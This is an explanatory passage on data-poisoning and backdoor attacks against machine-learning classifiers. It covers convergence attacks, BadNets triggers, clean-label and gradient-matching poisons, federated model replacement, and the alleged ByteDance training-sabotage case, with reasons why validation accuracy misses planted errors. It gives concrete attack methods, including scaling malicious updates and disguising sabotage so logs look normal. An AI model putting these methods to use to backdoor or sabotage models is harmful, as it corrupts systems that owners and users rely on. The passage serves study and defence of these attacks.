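For a two-class logistic regression model, the argument runs as follows. Take the target weights and imagine scaling them all up by the same small factor, which makes the model more confident in every answer. Let c be the rate at which the average loss on clean data rises. The poisoned examples have to offset this, so their loss must fall when the weights grow. However extreme a poisoned example is, its loss can fall at a rate of at most about 0.28. The number of poisoned examples, as a share of the clean ones, must therefore be at least

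c / 0.28

In a hypothetical case, an attacker wants a model that assigns a probability of 0.88 to its answer on every example and is wrong on a certain share of them.

| Share of clean examples the target model gets wrong | c | Minimum poison, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | No minimum |
| 15% | 0.06 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.76 | 273% |

A model that is 88% sure should be wrong about 12% of the time. If the model's confidence matches the data or falls short of it, the formula sets no minimum amount of poison. Once the model becomes overconfident, the clean examples counteract its overconfidence, and the amount of poison needed rises steeply. Lu and colleagues call this change a phase transition and report that most of the classifiers they studied have one.

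The threshold applies to one exact set of weights. A less confident model that makes the same mistakes has a lower threshold, so the formula doesn't set a firm upper limit on how much accuracy an attacker can destroy. But the formula also allows poisoned inputs of any size, while a real attacker may be restricted to valid pixel values.

Ordinary linear regression has no threshold, because its squared loss puts no limit on the influence of a single example. Even a tiny amount of sufficiently extreme data can move the fitted line anywhere, much as the −19 moved the average. Linear models are therefore not all equally easy to poison, and the loss function matters as well as the number of layers.

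The 2023 results also suggest that earlier attacks did less damage than was possible. When the attacker has more poison than the threshold requires, a method called Gradient Canceling can often build examples that bring training to the chosen weights. Lu and colleagues used it to do considerably more damage than previous attacks. The 2022 figures show what one good attack achieved with 3% poison, and a better attack could do more.

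### Attacks on large federated systems

In the ten-worker example, one participant in ten is an attacker. In a network of a million phones, the same share would be 100,000 phones. An attacker who had taken over 1,000 phones would have 0.1% of the network. If the server picked 100 phones at random for each round, about nine rounds in ten would include no compromised phone, and most of the others would include only one.

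A single attacker can stop a model from learning if the server accepts updates of any size, as Blanchard and colleagues proved. If the server instead shortens every update to a maximum size of 1, a single attacker in a round of 100 could reduce the average only from 1 to 0.98, and the next honest rounds would make up the difference.

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks under conditions like these and concluded that federated learning in production is highly robust to such attacks, even when the server uses only simple defences that add little overhead. They designed stronger attacks for the tests, so the result doesn't rest on weak ones. They attributed much of the earlier alarm to experiments that gave attackers unrealistic powers.

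This conclusion fits systems with very many participants and at least a basic defence. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies to a server with no defence. It also doesn't carry over easily to small groups. If ten hospitals train a model together and one is compromised, the attacker takes part in every round and supplies a tenth of the updates, as in the original example.

### Sabotage in the training code

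An attacker who can edit the training program can reverse the sign of each gradient descent step, which makes the program raise the loss instead of lowering it. On the function x², with a learning rate of 0.1, a normal step multiplies x by 0.8, while a reversed step multiplies it by 1.2. Doubling the learning rate can also make a converging run diverge, as happens on x² when the rate goes from 0.6 to 1.2.

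Former colleagues of Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allege that Tian made both kinds of change. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024. That October, Fortune (2024) reported, the company confirmed that it had fired someone who "maliciously interfered" with its model training. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance also disputed rumours that the sabotage had hit 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, and had cost tens of millions of dollars, calling those claims exaggerated.

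The parties still disagree about what happened. 钛媒体's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, compares three versions. In an internal notice of November 2024, ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code to attack a research project's training jobs in June and July, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. In a podcast interview in October 2026, Tian admitted using a program written with GPT to stall or stop one colleague's jobs about five times in ten days. Tian said the colleague had been taking other people's computing time, and rejected the word "poisoning".

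The former colleagues describe something much larger. Their statement, published online after the interview with the names of five people, dates the first sabotage to March 2024. It concerns two projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a video generator called Goku. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), from the business site Huxiu, they say that Tian altered the optimiser so that training moved towards higher error, and doubled the size of each step while the logs went on showing normal values. TMTPost's account of the statement adds several other alleged methods:

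- Tian mixed random noise into the weights of a text model that LlamaGen relied on, then rescaled them so that their overall size looked unchanged.
- Tian replaced the number that controls how the program shuffles its data with the current time in nanoseconds. The machines in a job then shuffled the data differently from one another, and nobody could replay a failed run to find the cause.
- Tian's code shut down some of the processes in a job at random.

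According to the former colleagues, Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, and later could barely run for two or three hours. Sudden jumps in the loss then made useful experiments impossible. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs around the clock, and Tian attended the meetings where they discussed possible causes. On 30 July, a team member found strange changes to the data-loading code on one machine. According to the login records, only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day, another colleague found suspicious files in Tian's personal directory.

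If this version is right, the case is a convergence attack in which the attacker took unusual care to make sabotage look like bad luck. Large training jobs fail for many innocent reasons, including faulty hardware, so engineers had plenty of other explanations to consider. Tian's own version is harder to classify, because stopping a job wastes time and money but leaves the weights unchanged, and the owner can restart from the last saved copy.

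ByteDance sued its former intern Tian Keyu in a Beijing court in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and a demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the news site ifeng. Tian accepted the award as fair. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

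## How does an attack plant a chosen error?

A convergence attack has to work against the clean data, because most ordinary examples keep moving the model back towards good answers. An attacker who wants only a few chosen errors can avoid much of that correction by changing the model's answers on inputs where the clean data barely constrain them.

### A backdoor in a digit classifier

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a dishonest outside trainer whose network has to pass the customer's validation check. The trainer copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to each copy and gives it a label of their choice. They then train the network on the originals and the copies together, without changing the architecture the customer specified.

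Their first test used the MNIST digits and a small convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, where clean images are always dark. They ran the attack 90 times, once for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell slightly. In every run, the attack succeeded on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger.

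In a more demanding version, the network had to label every digit carrying the trigger as the next one up (a 3 as a 4, for example), so it still needed to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. The attack success rate was 99.44%. The error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% without the attack.

Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They used small stickers as triggers and tried to make the network classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

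| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the averages obscure. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified their photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger can work as a physical object.

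### Why training picks up the trigger

The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression. As before, an image's gradient for one weight is the model's error multiplied by the pixel's value. Suppose the corner pixel is 0 in every clean image and 1 in every poisoned one. Clean images then contribute nothing to the gradient for the weight that connects this pixel to the total for the digit 0, so only the poisoned images change that weight. A poisoned 7 labelled as a 0 starts with an error close to −1, because the model gives "0" almost no probability and the target is 1. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight until the model classifies the poisoned images as zeros.

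Suppose an ordinary 7 gets a total of 9 for "7" and 0 for "0". Once the corner weight exceeds 9, the bright pixel changes the answer to "0", even for a 7 that was not in the training data. In a clean image the corner pixel is 0, so the weight adds nothing to the totals. The poisoned images also shift the weights for other pixels a little, but training on clean images counteracts those shifts.

*Mithridates* (2023) separates backdoors from other targeted attacks because backdoors work on new inputs, while the others only need the model to memorise particular training data.

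Models generally learn to use whatever features help them predict the labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls a feature strong if adding one example that contains it significantly changes the trained model, and assumes that a backdoor's trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. This is plausible for an effective backdoor, but a trigger isn't necessarily strong.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) added a trigger only to images whose labels were already correct. A network can recognise a picture of a bird without the trigger, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error. Even when a quarter of a class's images carried the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

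The attack then altered the poisoned images slightly to make their natural features harder to use, although a person would still agree with the labels. With 75 such images, one version of the attack had a success rate above 50% for half the classes. In a run with 300 poisoned images, the loss on those images was low throughout training when the trigger was present but stayed high when it was removed, which shows that the network was fitting them mainly through the trigger.

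Making a trigger more prominent can make the attack less successful. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear classifiers and finds that attack success peaks at a certain trigger strength and then declines. Beyond that point, the model fits the poisoned examples so easily that their loss has little influence on the weights. Experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same pattern.

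### Room for a second rule

Gu and colleagues explain a backdoor by imagining two networks side by side. One does the normal task, the other detects the trigger, and a final step overrides the normal answer when the trigger appears. The attacker can't add a second network, so the one the customer specified has to do both jobs.

Gu and colleagues found signs of this division inside the trained networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters, which detect small patterns, responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic sign network had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still responded after Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network without the backdoor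 scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define this spare room mathematically as memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, to which a type of model could assign any combination of labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. One such group might be digits with a bright corner pixel.

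Linear models have spare room whenever the ordinary data leave some dimensions unused, such as the dark corner pixel. The attacker can put the trigger in an unused dimension, and the model can learn a rule for it without changing its answers on inputs without the trigger. If there are enough unused dimensions, even a random trigger works, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions the data use. Manoj and Blum also prove that backdoors are impossible in some other learning problems. Their theory covers two-class problems in which a perfect classifier exists, so it is more useful for explaining how backdoors work than for predicting how a particular large network will behave.

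### Changing one answer with correctly labelled data

The simplest chosen-input attack adds the target image to the training set with a false label. A flexible network will memorise the false label, but the attacker must be able to set it, and anyone who inspects the image may notice the mistake. Clean-label attacks avoid both problems.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method based on feature collision. A neural network converts an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called its features, and the last layer uses these to choose a class. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain fish, t, as a dog. Starting from an ordinary picture of a dog, b, the attacker looks for a poisoned image p that minimises

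‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f gives an image's features, and the double bars measure distance. The first term is small when the network's features for p are close to those for the target fish. The second is small when p still looks like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person correctly labels p "dog". To fit that label, training moves the boundary between the classes until p is on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same features as p, so it usually ends up on that side too.

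Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They retrained only its last layer, using 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image, which made up 0.06% of the data. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, and accuracy on other test images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They acknowledge that the task was unusually favourable to the attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

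A single poisoned image failed when every layer could change. Training altered the early layers so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images made from different originals, with a faint copy of the target blended into each. These images, 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, made the network classify the target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

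Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, match gradients instead of features. If the target image were in the training set with a false label, it would contribute a gradient g that moves the weights towards the wrong answer. The attacker can't put it there, so the attack makes slight changes to correctly labelled images until the sum of their gradients, h, points in the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

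1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

This value is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if g is (3, 4), the value is 0 for h = (6, 8) and 1 for h = (4, −3). The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary greatly during training. If the directions are close enough and the training steps are small enough, training on the poisoned images also lowers the loss on the target with its false label, even though the target never appears in the training data.

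The attacker calculates the changes on an already trained model, but the victim starts from different weights, so the method depends on the gradients staying aligned throughout the victim's training run. Geiping and colleagues measured this alignment on ResNet-18. Training on poisoned data continued to favour the false label, whereas training on clean data soon began to work against that label.

They then attacked networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, which has over a million images. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet-18 gave the planted label in 80% of runs. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and they estimated that an earlier method would have taken over 500 days. The attack was much less reliable against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial training service whose architecture they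 didn't know. With 0.1% poison and larger pixel changes, the planted label was among the top five answers in all five runs but was the top answer in only one.

### Testing the attacks under the same conditions

These success rates come from different networks, datasets and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated several attacks in their original settings, then tested them all under the same rules. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 1% of the training images, again by at most 8 per pixel value. The researchers ran 100 trials per test and picked the targets at random.

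The comparison included Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of feature collision that uses several poisoned images together, and an early version of Turner and colleagues' backdoor. The table's middle two columns are for networks in which only the last layer was retrained.

| Attack | Original setting | Attacker knows the network | Attacker doesn't know the network | All layers trained from scratch |
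|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Ordinary training practices caused part of the decline. When the victim used standard stochastic gradient descent and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. The attack also depended on the exact target image, and mirroring that image at test time cut the rate to 7%. An attacker who wants a scanner to miss a particular suitcase would therefore have trouble if the suitcase arrived at a different angle.

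Gradient matching held up better. It succeeded 32% of the time on a second collection, TinyImageNet, although Bullseye Polytope reached 44% there. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Geiping and colleagues raised their average success rate to about 41% by designing the poison against six networks of three types. An attack with a one-in-four chance of success can still be worthwhile if the attacker loses little by failing. But Schwarzschild and colleagues show that near-certain success in the original experiments often depended on favourable settings. Their benchmark leaves out backdoors with false labels, such as BadNets, so it doesn't give the same reason to doubt those attacks.

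### One participant in a federated model

In federated learning, averaging the participants' updates dilutes a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement, in which the attacker trains a model to perform both the normal task and the planted one, then enlarges the update to offset the averaging. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, where an update of −19 outweighed nine honest ones, but here the attacker steers the shared model towards weights that perform both tasks. The method works best late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out.

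"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tests an attack in which a malicious participant scales up its model update so that it outweighs the others when the server averages them. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom the server picked ten per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes or cars in front of a striped wall. After one malicious participant had taken part in one round, the model classified these cars as birds almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on the main task did not suffer. An attacker who only poisoned their own data and sent an unscaled update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

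The backdoor tends to fade once the attacker leaves. Honest participants keep training the model on data that don't contain the planted rule, and their updates gradually overwrite the rule because it shares weights with the main task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The logistic regression backdoor would be an exception, since clean images give the corner pixel's weight no gradient.

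A backdoor fades faster the more that training on honest data changes the weights it depends on. Backdoors triggered by green cars faded faster than those triggered by striped walls, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect is because green cars are closer to the honest participants' images. They saw something similar in a word predictor trained on Reddit posts. About 94% of its weights represent individual words, and each participant changes only the weights for words in their own posts. Planted endings for rare sentences therefore tended to outlast those for common ones. Backdoors planted early in training also disappeared quickly, because honest updates were still large.

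*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than having several malicious participants send poisoned updates over many rounds. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) focused on these repeated attacks. They assumed that the attacker controlled 10% of participants and the server chose participants at random. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The table shows results for a server that simply averages the updates, on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer. "Duration" is the number of rounds after the attack for which the success rate stayed above 50%.

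| Type of trigger | CIFAR-10 success | Duration | FEMNIST success | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Unusual natural inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A duration of 299 means that the backdoor lasted essentially until the experiment ended, so a server cannot count on backdoors fading, even though they tend to. Part of the optimised triggers' success comes from weaknesses already present in the clean model, not from poisoning. Dao and colleagues report success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything.

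The benchmark also corrects some earlier claims. In the original experiments, the split pattern was more effective than a fixed one, but this relied on the assumption that the server would pick all the attackers in the same rounds. The published code for A3FL produced pixel values that no real image could have, and fixing the error made the attack much weaker. Dao and colleagues did confirm that model replacement works against a server with no defence, with an average success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 when all the attackers took part in a single round.

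They also found that a higher server learning rate made the model learn a fixed-pattern backdoor faster during the attack but lose it faster afterwards.

### Why it takes less poison than a convergence attack

Attackers who control only data can usually plant an error with far less poison than they would need to ruin a model. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues' convergence attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points with 3% poison. Turner and colleagues reproduced the BadNets backdoor on the same dataset with only 75 poisoned images, or 0.15%, and found it very effective. Gu and colleagues had reported that 10% was enough for their digit classifier, but they hadn't looked for the minimum.

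In the earlier example, labelling 80 of the 800 sevens as ones didn't change the model's answer for sevens in general. But if those 80 images also have a bright corner pixel, the model can fit all 800 labels by learning that sevens with the pixel are ones. The 720 clean sevens don't contradict that rule because none of them has the pixel.

Manoj and Blum show that, in their setting, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. If 500 are enough in a dataset of 10,000 (5%), they are also enough in a dataset of a million (0.05%). By contrast, Lu and colleagues show that to force a model to settle on overconfident bad weights, the number of poisoned examples must be at least a certain fraction of the number of clean ones, so the attacker needs more as the dataset grows.

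Flexible networks probably widen the gap between the two kinds of attack. Their ability to memorise a few outliers makes convergence attacks less effective, but it also lets them learn a planted exception.

Real networks don't follow the theory exactly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates showed no consistent trend, so a percentage from one experiment is a poor guide to another. The comparison also changes when the attacker can send parameter updates directly. If the server accepts updates of any size, a single participant can carry out either kind of attack.

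### Attempts on Gmail and VirusTotal

The NIST taxonomy describes attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal that tried to cause chosen errors in working services, but neither matches the laboratory attacks exactly.

The VirusTotal attackers did not rely on a trigger, and they targeted a whole ransomware family instead of one file chosen in advance. They were therefore attacking a subgroup, which is a broader target than the single images in laboratory attacks.

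The Gmail spammers probably cared even less about which messages got through, so their attempt resembles the indiscriminate integrity attack in the older classification. They used millions of emails, far more poison than the few dozen images in the experiments. One likely reason is that the spam had to outweigh a huge amount of honest mail containing many of the same words, whereas a trigger has no such data to outweigh.

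## Why does validation accuracy reveal one kind and miss the other?

Validation accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs. A convergence attack changes the model's answers on many of those inputs, so accuracy falls. A targeted attack mainly changes answers on inputs that a validation set almost never contains, so accuracy hardly changes.

### How far accuracy can move

Suppose we train the same model twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. Let S be the set of inputs on which the two models give different answers, and let P(S) be the probability that a randomly drawn ordinary input is in S.

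Outside S, the models agree, so they are right or wrong together. Any difference in their expected accuracy must come from inside S:

clean accuracy − poisoned accuracy = P(only the clean model is right) − P(only the poisoned model is right)

Both probabilities on the right concern inputs in S, and together they can't exceed P(S). Therefore

|clean accuracy − poisoned accuracy| ≤ P(S)

The size of the change in accuracy equals the share of answers that changed only if every changed answer goes from right to wrong, or every one goes from wrong to right. Changes in opposite directions cancel, and replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect on accuracy.

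To lower accuracy by five percentage points, a convergence attacker must change the model's answers on at least 5% of ordinary inputs. The attacker cannot avoid this, because the goal is to cause wrong answers on ordinary inputs. A validation set drawn at random from ordinary inputs will contain roughly the same share of affected inputs.

A backdoor attacker can use a set S that contains an enormous number of inputs but has almost no probability. In the digit classifier example, where the trigger is a bright corner pixel, every ordinary image has a copy with that pixel switched on. There are therefore as many copies as ordinary images, but none of the copies occurs in ordinary data. If the two models differ only on these copies, P(S) is zero and their expected accuracy is identical.

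Manoj and Blum include this condition in their definition of memorisation capacity. They add that training accuracy doesn't expose the backdoor either, because the model fits the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones.

In an ideal chosen-input attack, S contains a single photograph, which is almost certainly not in the validation set. Real attacks can also make the model misclassify similar photographs, which then belong to S too and can lower the accuracy.

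*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. Checking the model on held-out applications would expose poor overall accuracy but miss wrong answers on applications that are rare in the bank's data. The firm could plant a rule that approves anyone who makes a tiny change to the requested amount, then sell the trick to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the backdoored inputs must have "vanishing density" among ordinary inputs for the model to stay as accurate as an honestly trained one. In the notation above, P(S) must be close to zero.

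"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves an extreme version of the result, using a digital signature as the trigger. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can verify it. Someone with the key can change any input slightly and get whatever output they want. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program without the key can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A tester could compare both models on a validation set of any practical size and still see identical results. This attack requires control over the finished model, so the threat comes from an outside trainer, not from someone who only contributes data.

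### Ten thousand validation examples

A validation set gives only an estimate of accuracy, since another random sample would produce a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a model with accuracy p tested on n examples, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the usual formula:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model has 95% accuracy on 10,000 validation examples, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. If a convergence attack lowers accuracy to 90%, the drop is about 23 standard errors, far too large to be explained by sampling error.

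One planted error changes the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, about a twentieth of a standard error, and only if the chosen input is in the validation set.

Now suppose that a trigger occurs naturally in one ordinary input out of a million. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 validation examples contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, no triggered input is there to affect the result. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of validation set, again with a clean accuracy of 95%.

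| Validation examples | Standard error (points) | Five-point drop, in standard errors | Effect of one wrong answer (points) | Chance of including the one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 23 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 229 | 0.0001 | 63% |

A larger validation set makes a convergence attack easier to see but does little to expose a planted error. A set of a million examples will probably include the trigger, but the planted error is then one wrong answer among about 50,000 ordinary mistakes. A single planted error becomes harder to see in the average as the set grows, because the effect of one answer shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

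The figure of 23 standard errors is correct only if the developer knows the clean model's accuracy exactly. If the 95% is itself an estimate from a separate sample of 10,000, chance affects both measurements, so the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2, at about 0.31 points. A five-point drop is then about 16 standard errors.

Small test sets are much less reliable. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 4 points. If two models are compared without pairing their answers to each problem, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A convergence attack that lowered accuracy by ten points could therefore be mistaken for chance variation.

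Wang recommends a paired comparison, which compares two models' answers question by question. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, a poisoned model gets 30 wrong that the clean model got right, and 10 right that the clean model got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 0.2 points, which is less than one standard error for a single model. The paired standard error depends only on the 40 images where the results changed. It is about √40 / 10,000, or 0.06 points, so the drop is about three paired standard errors.

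A paired comparison might therefore detect a backdoor that slightly changes the model's ordinary answers. But it requires a clean model, which most victims don't have, and even two models trained on clean data can classify some images differently. It also can't detect changes on inputs that nobody tested.

### The same amount of poison, used in two ways

Khan and Abusager tested both kinds of attack on the same data, altering the same number of training images each time. They used the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, with 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each. They trained logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees.

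The convergence attack gave randomly picked training images a random wrong label. The backdoor attack used the white square again, with class 0 as the false label. The table shows accuracy on clean test images when 20% of the training images were poisoned.

| Dataset and model | No poison | Label flips | Backdoor | Attack success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
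| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

Label flips lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across both datasets, all three models and poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The backdoor lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, yet its success rate never fell below 96.67%. With 5% poison, the backdoored logistic regression model classified 1,802 of the 2,000 clean digits correctly, one more than the unpoisoned model. Label flips at the same rate lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 3.6 standard errors for a test set of this size.

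Khan and Abusager also calculated macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each class, so one badly damaged class would pull it down. Label flipping lowered macro-F1 by almost the same amount as accuracy. For logistic regression on MNIST with 20% poison, accuracy dropped by 7.05 points and macro-F1 by 7.16. They take this as a sign that the damage was spread over many classes.

Two results appear to break the general pattern. Label flips never lowered the random forest's accuracy by more than 0.75 points, while the backdoor lowered the linear SVM's by 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. Someone who judged only by accuracy would suspect the backdoored SVM and accept the forest with flipped labels. Only the SVM is a real exception, because its backdoor worked and also noticeably reduced accuracy. The forest's accuracy barely changed because the attack barely harmed it, and a convergence attack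 that leaves accuracy intact has failed. Each figure comes from a single run with a fixed random seed, so the smaller differences may be chance.

### Both aims in one distributed system

Baruch and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same distributed training system, in which 51 workers trained a shared image classifier. The attacker controlled 20% or 24% of the workers and kept the malicious updates within the normal spread of the honest ones. Without an attack, the MNIST model reached 96.1% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 model, a small network, reached 59.6%.

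To check how much damage such modest changes could do, they first shifted every parameter from every worker in each round, measuring the shift in standard deviations of the workers' values. The table gives the best accuracy each model reached.

| Dataset | No shift | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

No real attacker controls every worker, so Baruch and colleagues then ran the convergence attack on CIFAR-10 with only the compromised minority. They tested it against a server that simply averages the updates and against three rules designed to limit the influence of unusual ones. They report that accuracy dropped by 28% with simple averaging, 45% with trimmed mean, 66% with Krum and 52% with Bulyan. These drops must be relative to the original accuracy, because a model that starts at 59.6% can't lose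 66 percentage points. The second column below converts them into approximate accuracies, and the other columns show the targeted attacks on the same model.

| CIFAR-10: server's rule | Accuracy under the convergence attack | Clean accuracy, one chosen image | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% | 58.4% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
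| Krum | about 20% | 54.4% | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 54.2% | 51.9% | 84.3% |

In the chosen-image attack, the model had to give a false label to one particular training image, and it did so more than 95% of the time. The backdoor's trigger was a bright 5×5-pixel square in the upper-left corner. The targeted attacks on MNIST cost much less accuracy:

| MNIST: server's rule | Clean accuracy, one chosen image | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
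|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.4% | 96.0% | 36.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.4% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Krum | 95.3% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% |

The high clean accuracy in the plain-average rows is weak evidence of stealth, because averaging diluted the backdoor so much that it mostly failed. But in a separate MNIST run with larger changes, the backdoor succeeded every time against plain averaging, and clean accuracy was still 95.6%.

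Under every rule, the convergence attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy far more than either targeted attack did. But under Bulyan, the backdoor still lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, about 16 standard errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the attack on a chosen image lowered it by 5.4 points. In terms of the bound, these models differed from a clean one on many ordinary images as well as on the attacker's targets. In the published version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues report that backdoors also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

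A loss of that size is too large to pass as sampling error, but it can still escape notice. According to Baruch and colleagues, this is because the operators of a server training a model for a new task don't know what accuracy to expect. They might take 51.9% to mean that the task is hard. Recognizing such a loss from validation accuracy requires a baseline, such as an earlier version of the model, a published result or a second model trained on trusted data. A convergence attack that brings accuracy near random guessing is hard to miss even without a baseline, because accuracy that low is suspicious on almost any task.

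Even with a baseline, a fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu trained federated models with ten participants, one of whom planted a backdoor triggered by a small plus sign. They also varied how much the data differed between participants.

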